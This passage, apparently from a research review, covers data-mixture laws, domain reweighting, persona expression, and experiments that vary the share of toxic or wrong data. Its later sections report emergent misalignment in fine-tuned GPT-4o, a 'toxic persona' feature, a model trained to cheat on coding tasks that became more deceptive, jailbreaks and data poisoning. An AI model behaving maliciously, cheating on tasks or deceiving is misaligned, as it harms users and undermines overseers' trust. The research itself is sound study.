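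If two sources with equal c and b = 1 compete for a capacity so large that the shared skills take up almost none of it, each source gets capacity in proportion to the square root of its share of the data. A source with 10% of the data gets 25% of the capacity, and one with 1% gets about 9%.

The formula contains a threshold because the model learns all the shared skills before any rare ones. If the model has room for ten times as many skills as the two sources have in common, it learns none of the smaller source's rare skills until that source makes up about 1% of the mixture. Doubling the model's capacity lowers the threshold to about 0.25%.

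A corpus with an extreme style, such as pirate dialogue, does not fit the assumption that common skills are shared across sources, because its most common patterns include a dialect that no other source contains. The theory implies that a model should learn these patterns even when the corpus is a small share of the mixture, since they are frequent within the corpus and missing them adds a lot to the loss. Obscure knowledge, such as a forum's running jokes, would need a larger share. This reasoning covers only whether the model can write in the voice, and it may still rarely do so.

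The noise term matters most when choosing a mixture. Without it, the best training mixture would always match the text on which the researchers want low loss, and Dai and Zheng note that this contradicts experiments. With it, the best mixture gives extra weight to sources that are harder to learn. They tested their law on 64 existing models, each with 1 billion weights and trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. They fitted every law to some of the models and predicted the rest:

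| Law | Coefficients for 17 sources | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, with noise | 85 | 1.53% | 0.034 |
| Dai and Zheng, without noise | 51 | 2.06% | 0.051 |
| Additive | 595 | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| BiMix | 34 | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| RegMix, with decision trees | 289 | 6.48% | 0.136 |
| Exponential | 323 | 6.99% | 0.059 |

The exponential law comes last by relative error but is close to the additive law by absolute error, so part of the ranking depends on the measure. The older laws also have many coefficients to fit from few models. The additive law needs 35 coefficients for each source, and fewer than 64 models were available. Needing so many coefficients is a practical weakness, but it doesn't prove that the shape of the curve is wrong.

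The new law also predicted how the best mixture changes with model size. Dai and Zheng fitted it to models with 200 million weights and used it to choose a mixture for one with 700 million. That mixture gave a lower loss than the best mixture for the smaller models. In a second test, they fitted the law to models with 122 million weights and chose a mixture for one with 1 billion. This mixture matched the loss of one chosen with the additive law, even though that law used data from models of about the target size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model size in its law, and reports better benchmark scores than earlier methods on models with up to 55 billion weights.

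Dai and Zheng's law predicts loss only on the sources in the mixture. They leave extending it to new kinds of text and to practical tasks for future work, and a persona that leaks onto unfamiliar prompts involves both.

### Algorithms that choose the shares

*Domain reweighting* means choosing the shares with an algorithm instead of by hand. The best-known early method is *DoReMi*, which Xie, Pham and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works in four steps:

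1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. Start training a second small model, the proxy, and measure how much higher its loss is than the reference model's on each source. This gap is the *excess loss*.
3. At every training step, multiply each source's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The proxy learns more from sources with larger weights.
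4. Average the weights over the whole run and use them as the shares for the large model.

If two sources each have a weight of 50% and their excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1, one update moves the weights to about 55% and 45%. The rule is meant to keep the model from lagging far behind the reference model on any source. Each update also mixes in a small amount of uniform weighting so that no source's weight falls to zero.

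On the Pile, Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mixture for a model with 8 billion. The main web source's share rose from 11% to 61%. The large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, even those whose share had shrunk, and its accuracy on question-answering and completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. But when they chose the mixture with a 1-billion-parameter model, most of the added share went to a different web source, so the algorithm can evidently produce quite different mixtures for the same data.

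Later tests were less favourable. Chen, Hu and colleagues compared several methods with an even mix of the sources, using perplexity, the exponential of the loss. DoReMi did better than the even mix on three of their six combinations and worse on the other three. In the worst case, its perplexity was 6.9 points higher than the even mix's 41.6. The exponential law, fitted to ten training runs, beat the even mix on four combinations. Its worst result was on the full set of seven sources, where ten runs may have been too few to estimate the coefficients. A law with the right shape can therefore still lead to a poor mixture. One problem with DoReMi is that the excess loss varies from batch to batch, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that this can make the weights swing widely during training.

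Weights tuned for one collection of text may be wrong for another. *Chameleon* (2025) trained a model on a different collection from the Pile, using weights that Ye and colleagues had optimised for the Pile. This model predicted code and scientific papers better than one trained with *Chameleon*'s own mixture, but it predicted books and web text worse.

Aioli, the method that Chen, Hu and colleagues built in response, adjusts the shares during the main training run. It divides training into rounds. For part of each round, the model trains in short bursts on mixtures dominated by one source at a time, while Aioli records how the loss on every source changes. From these changes it estimates A_ij, the amount by which training on source j lowers the loss on source i. It then multiplies the share of source j by the exponential of a step size times the sum of A_ij over all i, and rescales the shares,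 so sources that help the others gain share. The model trains on the new mixture for the rest of the round. Aioli beat the even mix on all six combinations, but only by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity.

### What reweighting would do with a noisy extreme-style corpus

Suppose a developer adds 4chan posts to a mixture and uses DoReMi to set their share. A model can learn the posts' consistent slang, but no model can predict their names, in-jokes and abrupt changes of subject well. Subtracting the reference model's loss from the proxy's is meant to remove this unpredictable part. If the reference model's loss on the posts is 4.0 and the proxy's is 4.1, the excess loss is only 0.1. A cleaner source with losses of 2.0 and 2.3 has an excess loss of 0.3, so its share grows and the posts' share shrinks, even though its losses are much lower. The posts would gain share only while the reference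 model had learned their slang and the proxy had not.

The subtraction is imperfect, however, because DoReMi sets any negative gap on a token to zero before averaging. If the proxy's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference model's on half the tokens and 0.4 lower on the other half, the two models have the same average loss, but DoReMi computes an excess loss of 0.2. Text on which the models' losses often differ in both directions, as they might on erratic forum posts, can therefore gain weight even when there is nothing left to learn from it.

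In Xie and colleagues' experiments, DoReMi raised the weights of some informal sources and lowered those of others. They ran it repeatedly on the data for GLaM, an earlier Google model, using each round's weights to train the next reference model. Between the first and second rounds, forums fell from 16% to 4% of the mixture, while conversations rose from 10% to 22%. On the Pile, comments from Hacker News rose from 0.75% to 1.34%, but Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, fell from 9.3% to 1.5%.

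Aioli would treat the posts differently, because it counts their effect on other sources. Suppose that in one round, training on the posts lowers the loss on the posts by 0.30 but raises the loss on each of six other sources by 0.02. The total benefit is 0.18. If training on an encyclopedia lowers the loss on the encyclopedia by 0.10 and the loss on each of six other sources by 0.03, the total benefit is 0.28, so Aioli would raise the encyclopedia's weight relative to the posts. The posts would get their largest share early in training, when the model has the most to learn about them.

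Neither rule has a term for how often the finished model should sound like a forum poster. If a developer wants that voice in 30% of answers, both rules could lower the loss as intended while moving the mixture away from that goal.

### Mixing methods for fine-tuning

The methods above start from an untrained model, so their recommendations may not suit a chat model that has already learned most of what the mixture contains. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, designed a law for fine-tuning. If n_i is the number of tokens from source i and M is the number from all other sources, the law is

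L_i = C_i·(n_i + k_i·M^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i.

The bracketed term is the effective amount of data for source i. It includes all of the source's own tokens, plus tokens from the other sources at a discount set by k_i and α_i. C_i scales the part of the loss that data can reduce, β_i sets how fast that part falls as the effective data grows, and E_i is the loss that more data cannot remove.

To fit the law for three sources, Li and colleagues first trained a model on 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, mathematics and code. They then changed one source at a time to a third, half, twice or three times that amount, for 13 runs in all. For Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted coefficients imply that 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code were equivalent to only about 340 tokens of instructions. They also imply that increasing the instructions ninefold, from the smallest amount tested to the largest,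 lowers the loss on instructions by only about 4%.

Across four models and three data budgets, training on this method's mixtures gave a perplexity on average only 0.66% higher than training on the best of 21 mixtures on a grid. The best shares changed with the budget, so a share that works for 5 million tokens may not be best for 200 million. In a separate test on medical questions, the method's mixture was 68% general instructions and 32% medical data. The model trained on it scored 76.8%, compared with 76.4% for one trained on the same amount of purely medical data, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the mixture is better.

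*FastMix* (2026) describes two other methods for choosing a fine-tuning mixture. IDEAL estimates how much each source contributes to performance on later tasks and rebalances the data accordingly. The paper's own method uses gradient descent to find a mixture and cuts the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to about one.

Persona corpora are often very small, which is a practical problem for all of these methods. If a character has only 50,000 tokens of dialogue, a 10% share of a 10-million-token run requires 20 passes over it. Most mixing methods assume an unlimited supply of every source. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that limits on repetition considerably change which mixture is best, so a formula fitted to unrepeated text may be misleading when the persona data repeats many times.

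### Small changes in loss, large changes in persona

Even when a law predicts loss well, the loss may not track the model's behavior. Li and colleagues used their method to reweight the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-70B. Perplexity on held-out examples of precise instruction-following improved from 2.17 to 2.06, but the model's score on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey exact instructions, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. They say the likely cause is that their mixture repeated a limited set of instruction examples many times. For Qwen2.5-32B, both perplexity on the same kind of text and the IFEval score improved. On another dataset, Orca, they found no correlation between validation loss and benchmark scores.

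The gap can be even larger for personas. When both sources have the same prompts, the ideal model of the previous section answers as the pirate at a rate equal to the pirate's share, h. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) proves that a sufficiently flexible model comes close to this. Such a model gives a pirate answer h times the probability that a pure pirate model would, ignoring the tiny chance that the ordinary assistant would write the same thing. Its loss on the whole answer is therefore higher than the pure model's by −log h. This increase doesn't depend on the answer's length, because it arises only once, as the model identifies which character is speaking.

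Spread over an answer of 200 tokens, the cost is very small:

| Pirate share and expression rate | Extra loss per token on pirate answers | Extra loss per token on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0230 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0115 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

When a model goes from answering as a pirate 1% of the time to 50% of the time, its loss on pirate text changes by about 0.02 per token. This is smaller than the average error of Dai and Zheng's law (0.034), even though that law was the most accurate in their comparison. At temperature 0, an even smaller change in loss can accompany a larger change in behavior. Raising the pirate share of the training data from 49% to 51% can take the model from never answering as a pirate to always doing so, but it changes the loss on pirate text by only about 0.0002 per token.

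Most of the drop in loss that a mixing law describes comes from the model learning how the pirate writes, including vocabulary, grammar and favourite subjects. A model can learn all of that and still answer as the default assistant nearly every time. A model that always answers as a pirate may also imitate one poorly and have a high loss on real pirate dialogue.

Averaging the loss over all tokens hides the part that matters most for the persona. In the ideal model, nearly all of the extra loss from having to identify the speaker falls on the first few tokens of an answer. If the opening word is enough to identify the pirate, the extra loss on that word is 4.6 when the pirate makes up 1% of the data and 0.7 at 50%, a difference that is easy to measure. Developers could therefore track the loss on openings separately from the rest of each answer to get an early sign of which character will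 dominate.

Another option is to choose a mixture by measuring behaviour directly. *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains a separate model on each source, averages the models' weights in different proportions, and scores the averaged models on benchmarks. The best-scoring proportions become the shares for the real training run. The averaged models ranked in nearly the same order as models trained on the corresponding mixtures (rank correlation above 0.9). The same procedure could use the expression rate as its score, but benchmark ability may blend more smoothly between models than a persona does. An average of a pirate model and an ordinary one might sound slightly like a pirate in every answer, while a model trained on the mixture might switch between the two voices.

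## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of one corpus

In mixing laws, loss falls smoothly as a source's share grows. But *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a source has almost no effect until its share passes a threshold.

### A threshold for remembering facts

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, mixed them with educational web pages, and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the result. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, and each used one of five wordings. To test recall, the team gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right city.

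A model with 70 million weights, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, gave these results, averaged over three runs:

| Biography share of tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%, so the model learned essentially nothing at shares up to 20% and very little at 25%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies scored near zero at shares up to 30% and about 80% at 40%. The jump also appears in the loss on unseen text, so it is not a side effect of scoring only exact matches.

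Longer training did not help models trained at a 20% share, although it removed the apparent threshold in the toy model described earlier. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-weight model at that share for 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length. The model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing, whereas about 400 exposures at a 40% share had been enough for 40% accuracy. Training the 410-million-weight model four times as long at the same 20% share did not help either.

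The team also measured how many training steps the smaller model needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Above a 40% share, the number of steps was inversely proportional to the share. Below 40%, it rose much faster as the share fell, and at 25% the model needed more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares predicted. Changing the batch size or the learning rate did not alter the pattern.

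### Why a model would ignore part of its data

The 70-million-weight model had enough capacity to store the facts. One person's five attributes contain about 46 bits of information, so 320,000 people need about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues use an estimate from earlier experiments of 2 bits per weight, at which the model could hold about 140 million bits.

Their explanation is that training fills a model's capacity the way a sensible traveller fills a knapsack, choosing whatever is worth most for the space it takes. This is the competition for capacity that Dai and Zheng also assume. Let r be the biographies' share and p the frequency with which any one fact comes up within the biographies. Storing one more bit of biographical fact lowers the loss on the whole mixture by r·p. Let g be the amount by which one more bit of capacity lowers the loss on web text. Spending the bit there lowers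 the mixture's loss by (1−r)·g. The best use of a model's capacity therefore includes the facts only if

r/(1−r) > g/p.

If g is a third of p, the threshold is a share of 25%. Below that share, every bit of capacity is better used for web text, however long training lasts. Above it, the model starts to move capacity to the facts. Each bit taken from web text makes the remaining web-text bits more valuable, so recall climbs steeply but need not jump straight to 100%.

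Larger models have lower thresholds because they have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, which makes g smaller. If the loss on web text falls as a power of model size M, with exponent α, the threshold share is approximately proportional to

1/(p·M^(α+1)).

To test this, Gu and colleagues made some biographies far more common than others and measured the frequency below which each model's recall dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as M^(−1.152), where M is the number of weights in the model. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent was −1.283. At the measured exponent, a model with ten times as many weights can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

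Released models show a looser version of the pattern. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity a subject needed fell roughly as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. When they used the fitted line to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion weights.

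Thresholds for single facts are compatible with the smooth curves of the mixing laws. The invented biographies are all equally common and equally hard to learn, so a model starts learning them all at about the same share. A real source such as Wikipedia contains facts that vary widely in frequency and difficulty, and many small jumps at different shares can add up to what looks like a smooth curve. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about real data. They also warn that tests on small models can mislead, since a source that is useless to a small model at a 5% share may be valuable to a large one.

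### Two ways to get past the threshold

A developer could raise the share of biographies, but that reduces the model's general ability. When Gu and colleagues raised it to 30% for the 410-million-parameter model, the model's average score on five benchmarks was 2.1 points lower than with training on web text alone, and it still recalled almost none of the biographies.

Removing some of the biographies improved accuracy. With fewer people in the data, each remaining fact appears more often, which raises p and lowers the threshold. At a fixed 20% share, accuracy rose from 0.4% with all the biographies to 23.5% with a quarter of them and 39.8% with 56% of them. With 62.5% of them, accuracy fell to 1.2% because each fact had again become too rare.

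Their other remedy is to add the same facts in a shorter form. They reduced Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people to one line each, giving name, birth date and occupation. They mixed these lines into the biographies, kept the combined share of the training data at 10%, and continued training an existing model. When the short lines had 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. Corpora with the same share can therefore have very different effects, depending on how often they repeat what the model is supposed to learn.

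### Whether a voice would have the same threshold

Gu and colleagues did not test voices or personas, so applying their theory to a voice is an inference. Like Dai and Zheng's, their theory suggests that a voice needs a far smaller share than obscure facts do. In the biographies, a given fact about one person appears about once every 32 million tokens. If a pirate says "me" for "my" once every hundred tokens, that habit is 320,000 times as frequent. If storing the habit also takes about as many bits as storing a fact, a threshold of 25% for the facts becomes about 0.0001% for the habit. A chat model pretrained on plenty of pirate dialogue may need to store even less, because it can already produce the voice and fine-tuning only has to change when it does so.

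A character's biography is more like the invented ones. A pirate corpus might name the ship's cook only twice, so a model fine-tuned on it could learn the dialect but still give the cook a different name each time someone asks. Adding a short list of facts about the character might help, by analogy with the shortened biographies.

Some voices might also require a new skill. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they hid examples of two simple tasks, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers, in a corpus of mathematical text. The model solved problems it had never seen, so it was not memorising answers. Finding the largest number in a list shouldn't take many bits to store, but the examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical text, so rarity may explain the threshold. Another possibility is that some procedures are hard to discover. If so, a character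 who always speaks in rhyme could have a higher threshold than one who repeats a stock word such as "arr".

The theory also assumes that the two sources share no information, but a pirate and an ordinary assistant have most of their grammar and knowledge in common. It describes only what a model stores and doesn't cover which voice the model uses by default.

### Varying the share of 4chan posts

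In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the share of pretraining data from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a very distinctive voice, though they measured toxicity, not style. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about 1 billion weights, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts. The stated share of 4chan rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. The total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, so the highest share was nearer 22% of all tokens.

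The team expected the posts to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, so rare concepts end up sharing directions with unrelated ones. In a tiny model that represented 12 sequences in four dimensions, adding data for the rare sequences made their directions overlap less with the others. If the same holds for toxicity, a model that has seen more of it should be easier to steer away from toxicity without damaging anything else.

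To check this in Olmo-1B, they trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of each attention head to separate toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model with a 25% share of 4chan posts than in the one with none. The average gain was small, but more heads had very accurate probes, and steering uses those heads. The team compared only these two models, so it is unclear whether the representation improved steadily or suddenly as the share increased.

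They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another was *activation steering*, which pushes 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the model without 4chan posts and the second is for the model with a 10% share:

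| Treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
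| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without any treatment, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan posts, up to a share of 20%. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the toxicity of the model trained without 4chan posts. Li, Chen and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and datasets of this size and advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

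Part of the 10% model's advantage comes with a larger increase in loss. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the model trained only on web text. A fairer comparison is between treatments that end at about the same loss, such as medium steering of the 10% model (2.85) and strong steering of the web-text model (2.88). There, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. Its advantage is clearer with weak steering, where it has lower loss and is less toxic on both sets than the web-text model with medium steering.

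The results after fine-tuning are the most informative about personas. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model pretrained without 4chan posts had a ToxiGen toxicity score of 39.3, and the model pretrained with a 20% share of them scored 38.2. The posts therefore made almost no difference to how toxic the fine-tuned model was. However, the score doesn't measure whether a model picked up harmless forum slang, and these models were small, so larger ones might behave differently. Fine-tuning a chat model on 4chan posts is also a different intervention, because the model then sees the posts last.

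The posts did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no posts to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at a 25% share.

The best share also depends on the corpus. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) varied the share of a mathematical reasoning corpus from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The corpus had 277 million tokens and each run used 10 billion, so runs at the highest shares repeated it up to 36 times. The best share was higher for harder material and lower when the researchers withheld more of the material from training. A good share for a large and varied forum archive could therefore be too high for one character's dialogue.

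### Effects that appear only after later training

A corpus's share of pretraining can have effects that appear only after later fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which models were pretrained with various shares of music text and then trained on more of it. Right after this second stage, the loss on music text was nearly the same whatever the pretraining share. When the models were then fine-tuned on chemistry, those with a higher share of music in pretraining forgot less about music. In another version, the total amount of music text was the same for every model. Moving more of it into pretraining led to a higher loss on music before the chemistry training but a lower one afterward.

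If personas behave like knowledge of music, two chat models could sound identical and still react differently to the same persona fine-tuning, because one was pretrained on far more text in that kind of voice.

Pretraining text about AI can strongly affect how a model behaves as an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on data that differed only in its content about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training on assistant data weakened these effects but did not remove them, unlike the effect of 4chan posts on toxicity after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that documents about AI describe the role the model will later play, whereas forum posts describe other people.

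### A written persona in pretraining

Minder and colleagues went further and added text in the assistant's voice to the pretraining data. A language model read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing the relevant articles of a 35-article constitution that covered subjects such as honesty, harm and privacy. The team inserted the reflection at a random point in the document, after a special marker that later also introduced the assistant's turns in chat. The model being trained could not use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it still learned to predict ordinary web text.

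The reflections made up only 0.55% of the tokens. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had rated as harmful and half from a random sample of other documents, so that the persona would not appear only next to harmful text.

The main models had 3 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, one was trained on them only in the final stage, and one was not trained on them at all. All three were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of the constitution and the model without them scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After fine-tuning, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. In a test of moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the gap between these two models in how often they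 chose a risky action grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. As in the music experiments, most of the effect of the pretraining data became visible only after more training.

The fine-tuning answers also had to match the persona. In the standard version, a language model that followed the constitution wrote every answer, including those to harmless questions. When the team used the original answers to the same prompts instead, most of the advantage on the moral dilemmas disappeared. They use the term *persona binding* for when fine-tuning successfully attaches the assistant to a persona the model has already learned. To check that some of the persona came from pretraining, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article. The model trained with reflections still cited that article about a fifth as often as after full fine-tuning, while the model trained without reflections never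 cited it.

The same amount of persona text had different effects depending on when it appeared and how it was written. Reflections in the final stage alone had little effect on constitution scores or moral dilemmas, but they protected the model against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers, at least as well as reflections throughout pretraining. In tests on smaller models, rewriting the reflections in the third person or replacing them with summaries removed nearly all of the gain on the constitution test. The gain also depended on scale. In a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, reflections throughout pretraining improved the result on moral dilemmas by only 2.2 points. The team changed model size and training length together, so it's unclear which mattered.

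In a test on the smaller models, the team kept reflections only in the harmful documents or only in the others. This was the closest they came to varying the share of reflections in pretraining. Each restriction left out about half of the annotated text and lowered both the constitution score and the resistance to jailbreaks. But each also changed which kind of document carried the reflections, so the effect of the share alone is unclear.

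Minder and colleagues tested fine-tuning sets with 0, 5, 10, 30 and 60% safety prompts, keeping the total number of conversations fixed. The success rate of jailbreaks dropped sharply between 0 and 5% and improved only modestly after that. The constitution and dilemma scores hardly changed at any share, and the models that had seen reflections throughout pretraining kept their lead. The researchers conclude that pretraining determines these values.

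The drop in jailbreaks shows that a 5% share can be enough to teach a specific behaviour, though 5% of this set is still 15,000 conversations. The sweep is less informative about how large a persona's share has to be, because every answer in the set was written in the persona's voice, even when there were no safety prompts. The flat scores therefore show that the persona does not need to be taught on dangerous subjects in particular. A sweep to measure how much of the fine-tuning set the persona needs would keep the prompts the same and vary the share of answers in its voice. The team tested only shares of 0 and 100%.

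## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the share of bad answers

In Minder and colleagues' fine-tuning sweep, a 5% share of safety prompts sharply reduced jailbreaks. Sweeps that vary the share of bad answers have found higher thresholds, but these depend heavily on the subject and on the rest of the mixture.

### OpenAI's sweep on GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and the other mixed correct with subtly incorrect health advice. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a judge look for malice or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

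Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong (1,500 examples). With code, it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure (4,500 examples), and even then it was mild. Part of the gap comes from the data, since insecure code misaligned GPT-4o less than wrong advice did even when every answer was bad. The test may also contribute, because about ten of its 44 questions concern health, and a model that had learned only to give bad health advice could fail some of them. Wang and colleagues don't present 25% as a safe limit, because earlier poisoning attacks changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

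A feature inside the models called the "toxic persona" became substantially more active when only 5% of the answers in either series (300 examples) were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

To find this feature, the team trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer on pretraining text. The search had four steps:

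1. Compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and record how much each feature's average activation rises on the 44 questions.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that rise most.
3. Steer the original model by adding each feature's direction to its activations, and check whether it becomes misaligned. Then subtract the direction from the fine-tuned models' activations and check whether they recover.
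4. For the ten features with the strongest effects, read the texts that activate them most.

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. It activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

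Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The tone of the bad answers seems to affect which characters they bring out. This makes it more plausible that a purely stylistic corpus would work through similar features, though Wang and colleagues did not test one.

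A feature can change well before behaviour does because a persona can become far more likely and still be rare. If its probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, a test of 44 answers has about a 64% chance of missing it. The thresholds of 25% and 75% may therefore mark where a gradual change becomes visible. The feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

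### A larger sweep with contradictory summaries

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. Each set covered code, finance, health or law, and 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of its answers were wrong. In every subject except code, they tested obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers separately, which gave 35 combinations. They ran each combination with three random seeds, although the published tables show no variation between seeds.

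The paper's summaries of its results contradict each other. The results section describes the effects of 10–25% wrong data as "insignificant" for both performance and moral alignment. The discussion reports that the same amounts raised dangerous and misaligned outputs by an order of magnitude, and the conclusion describes a "dramatic drop" at 10%.

Their figures support the results section. The table gives the percentage of answers that were poor or dangerous, calculated from their grade counts. Each percentage is based on about 100 questions on the training subject, or about 50 for subtle errors in finance and health. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for obviously wrong training answers and the second is for subtly wrong ones.

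| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 8% / 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% / 6% | 56% / 22% | 41% / 10% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% / 67% | 77% / 84% | 90% / 85% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave poor or dangerous answers to 4% of the code questions and none in the other subjects. By this standard, a 10% share of wrong answers in the fine-tuning data therefore did no measurable harm. Ouyang and colleagues also published "alignment" percentages, but several of these were 0 for models that gave no bad answers, so the grade counts are more reliable.

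The share of finance answers that the judge rated excellent did fall sharply, from 89% for the original model to 16% after fine-tuning with 10% obviously wrong answers. But it was also about 17% when half the answers were wrong, so something about the fine-tuning other than the errors probably lowered the grades, perhaps training answers that were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. The sweep didn't include a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which would have settled this. The "100% correct" point in the graphs is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning.

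The steep rise above 50% may be partly due to sampling at temperature 0, where even a perfectly fitted model can give no bad answers until they make up at least half the data. Sampling the same models at temperature 1 would show whether bad answers were becoming more likely at lower shares.

On general questions, harmful answers appeared only with an even larger share of wrong training answers. The finance and law models gave none until more than half of their training answers were wrong. With 75% wrong, the rate of harmful answers was between 0 and 9.5%, and with 90% wrong it was between 22.5% and 46.5%. The code models gave no harmful answers at any share. For health, the published table repeats the finance results, so the health results can't be compared with the 25% threshold that Wang and colleagues found.

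As the share of bad answers in the training data grew, models gave more bad answers on the training subject and more harmful answers on other subjects, but the second rate stayed much lower. With obviously wrong legal advice, the two rates were 41% and 2.3% at a 75% share, and 90% and 29.7% at a 90% share. In full fine-tuning, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the two rates often fell on a straight line after a *probit* transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%.

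### Share, count and training steps

These sweeps don't show whether misalignment depends on the share of bad answers or on their number. In a set of 6,000 examples, raising the share from 5% to 25% adds 1,200 bad examples and removes 1,200 good ones. The higher share, the added bad examples or the loss of good ones could each cause the misalignment. Some research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful examples in training data, finds that the number of bad examples matters more than their share.

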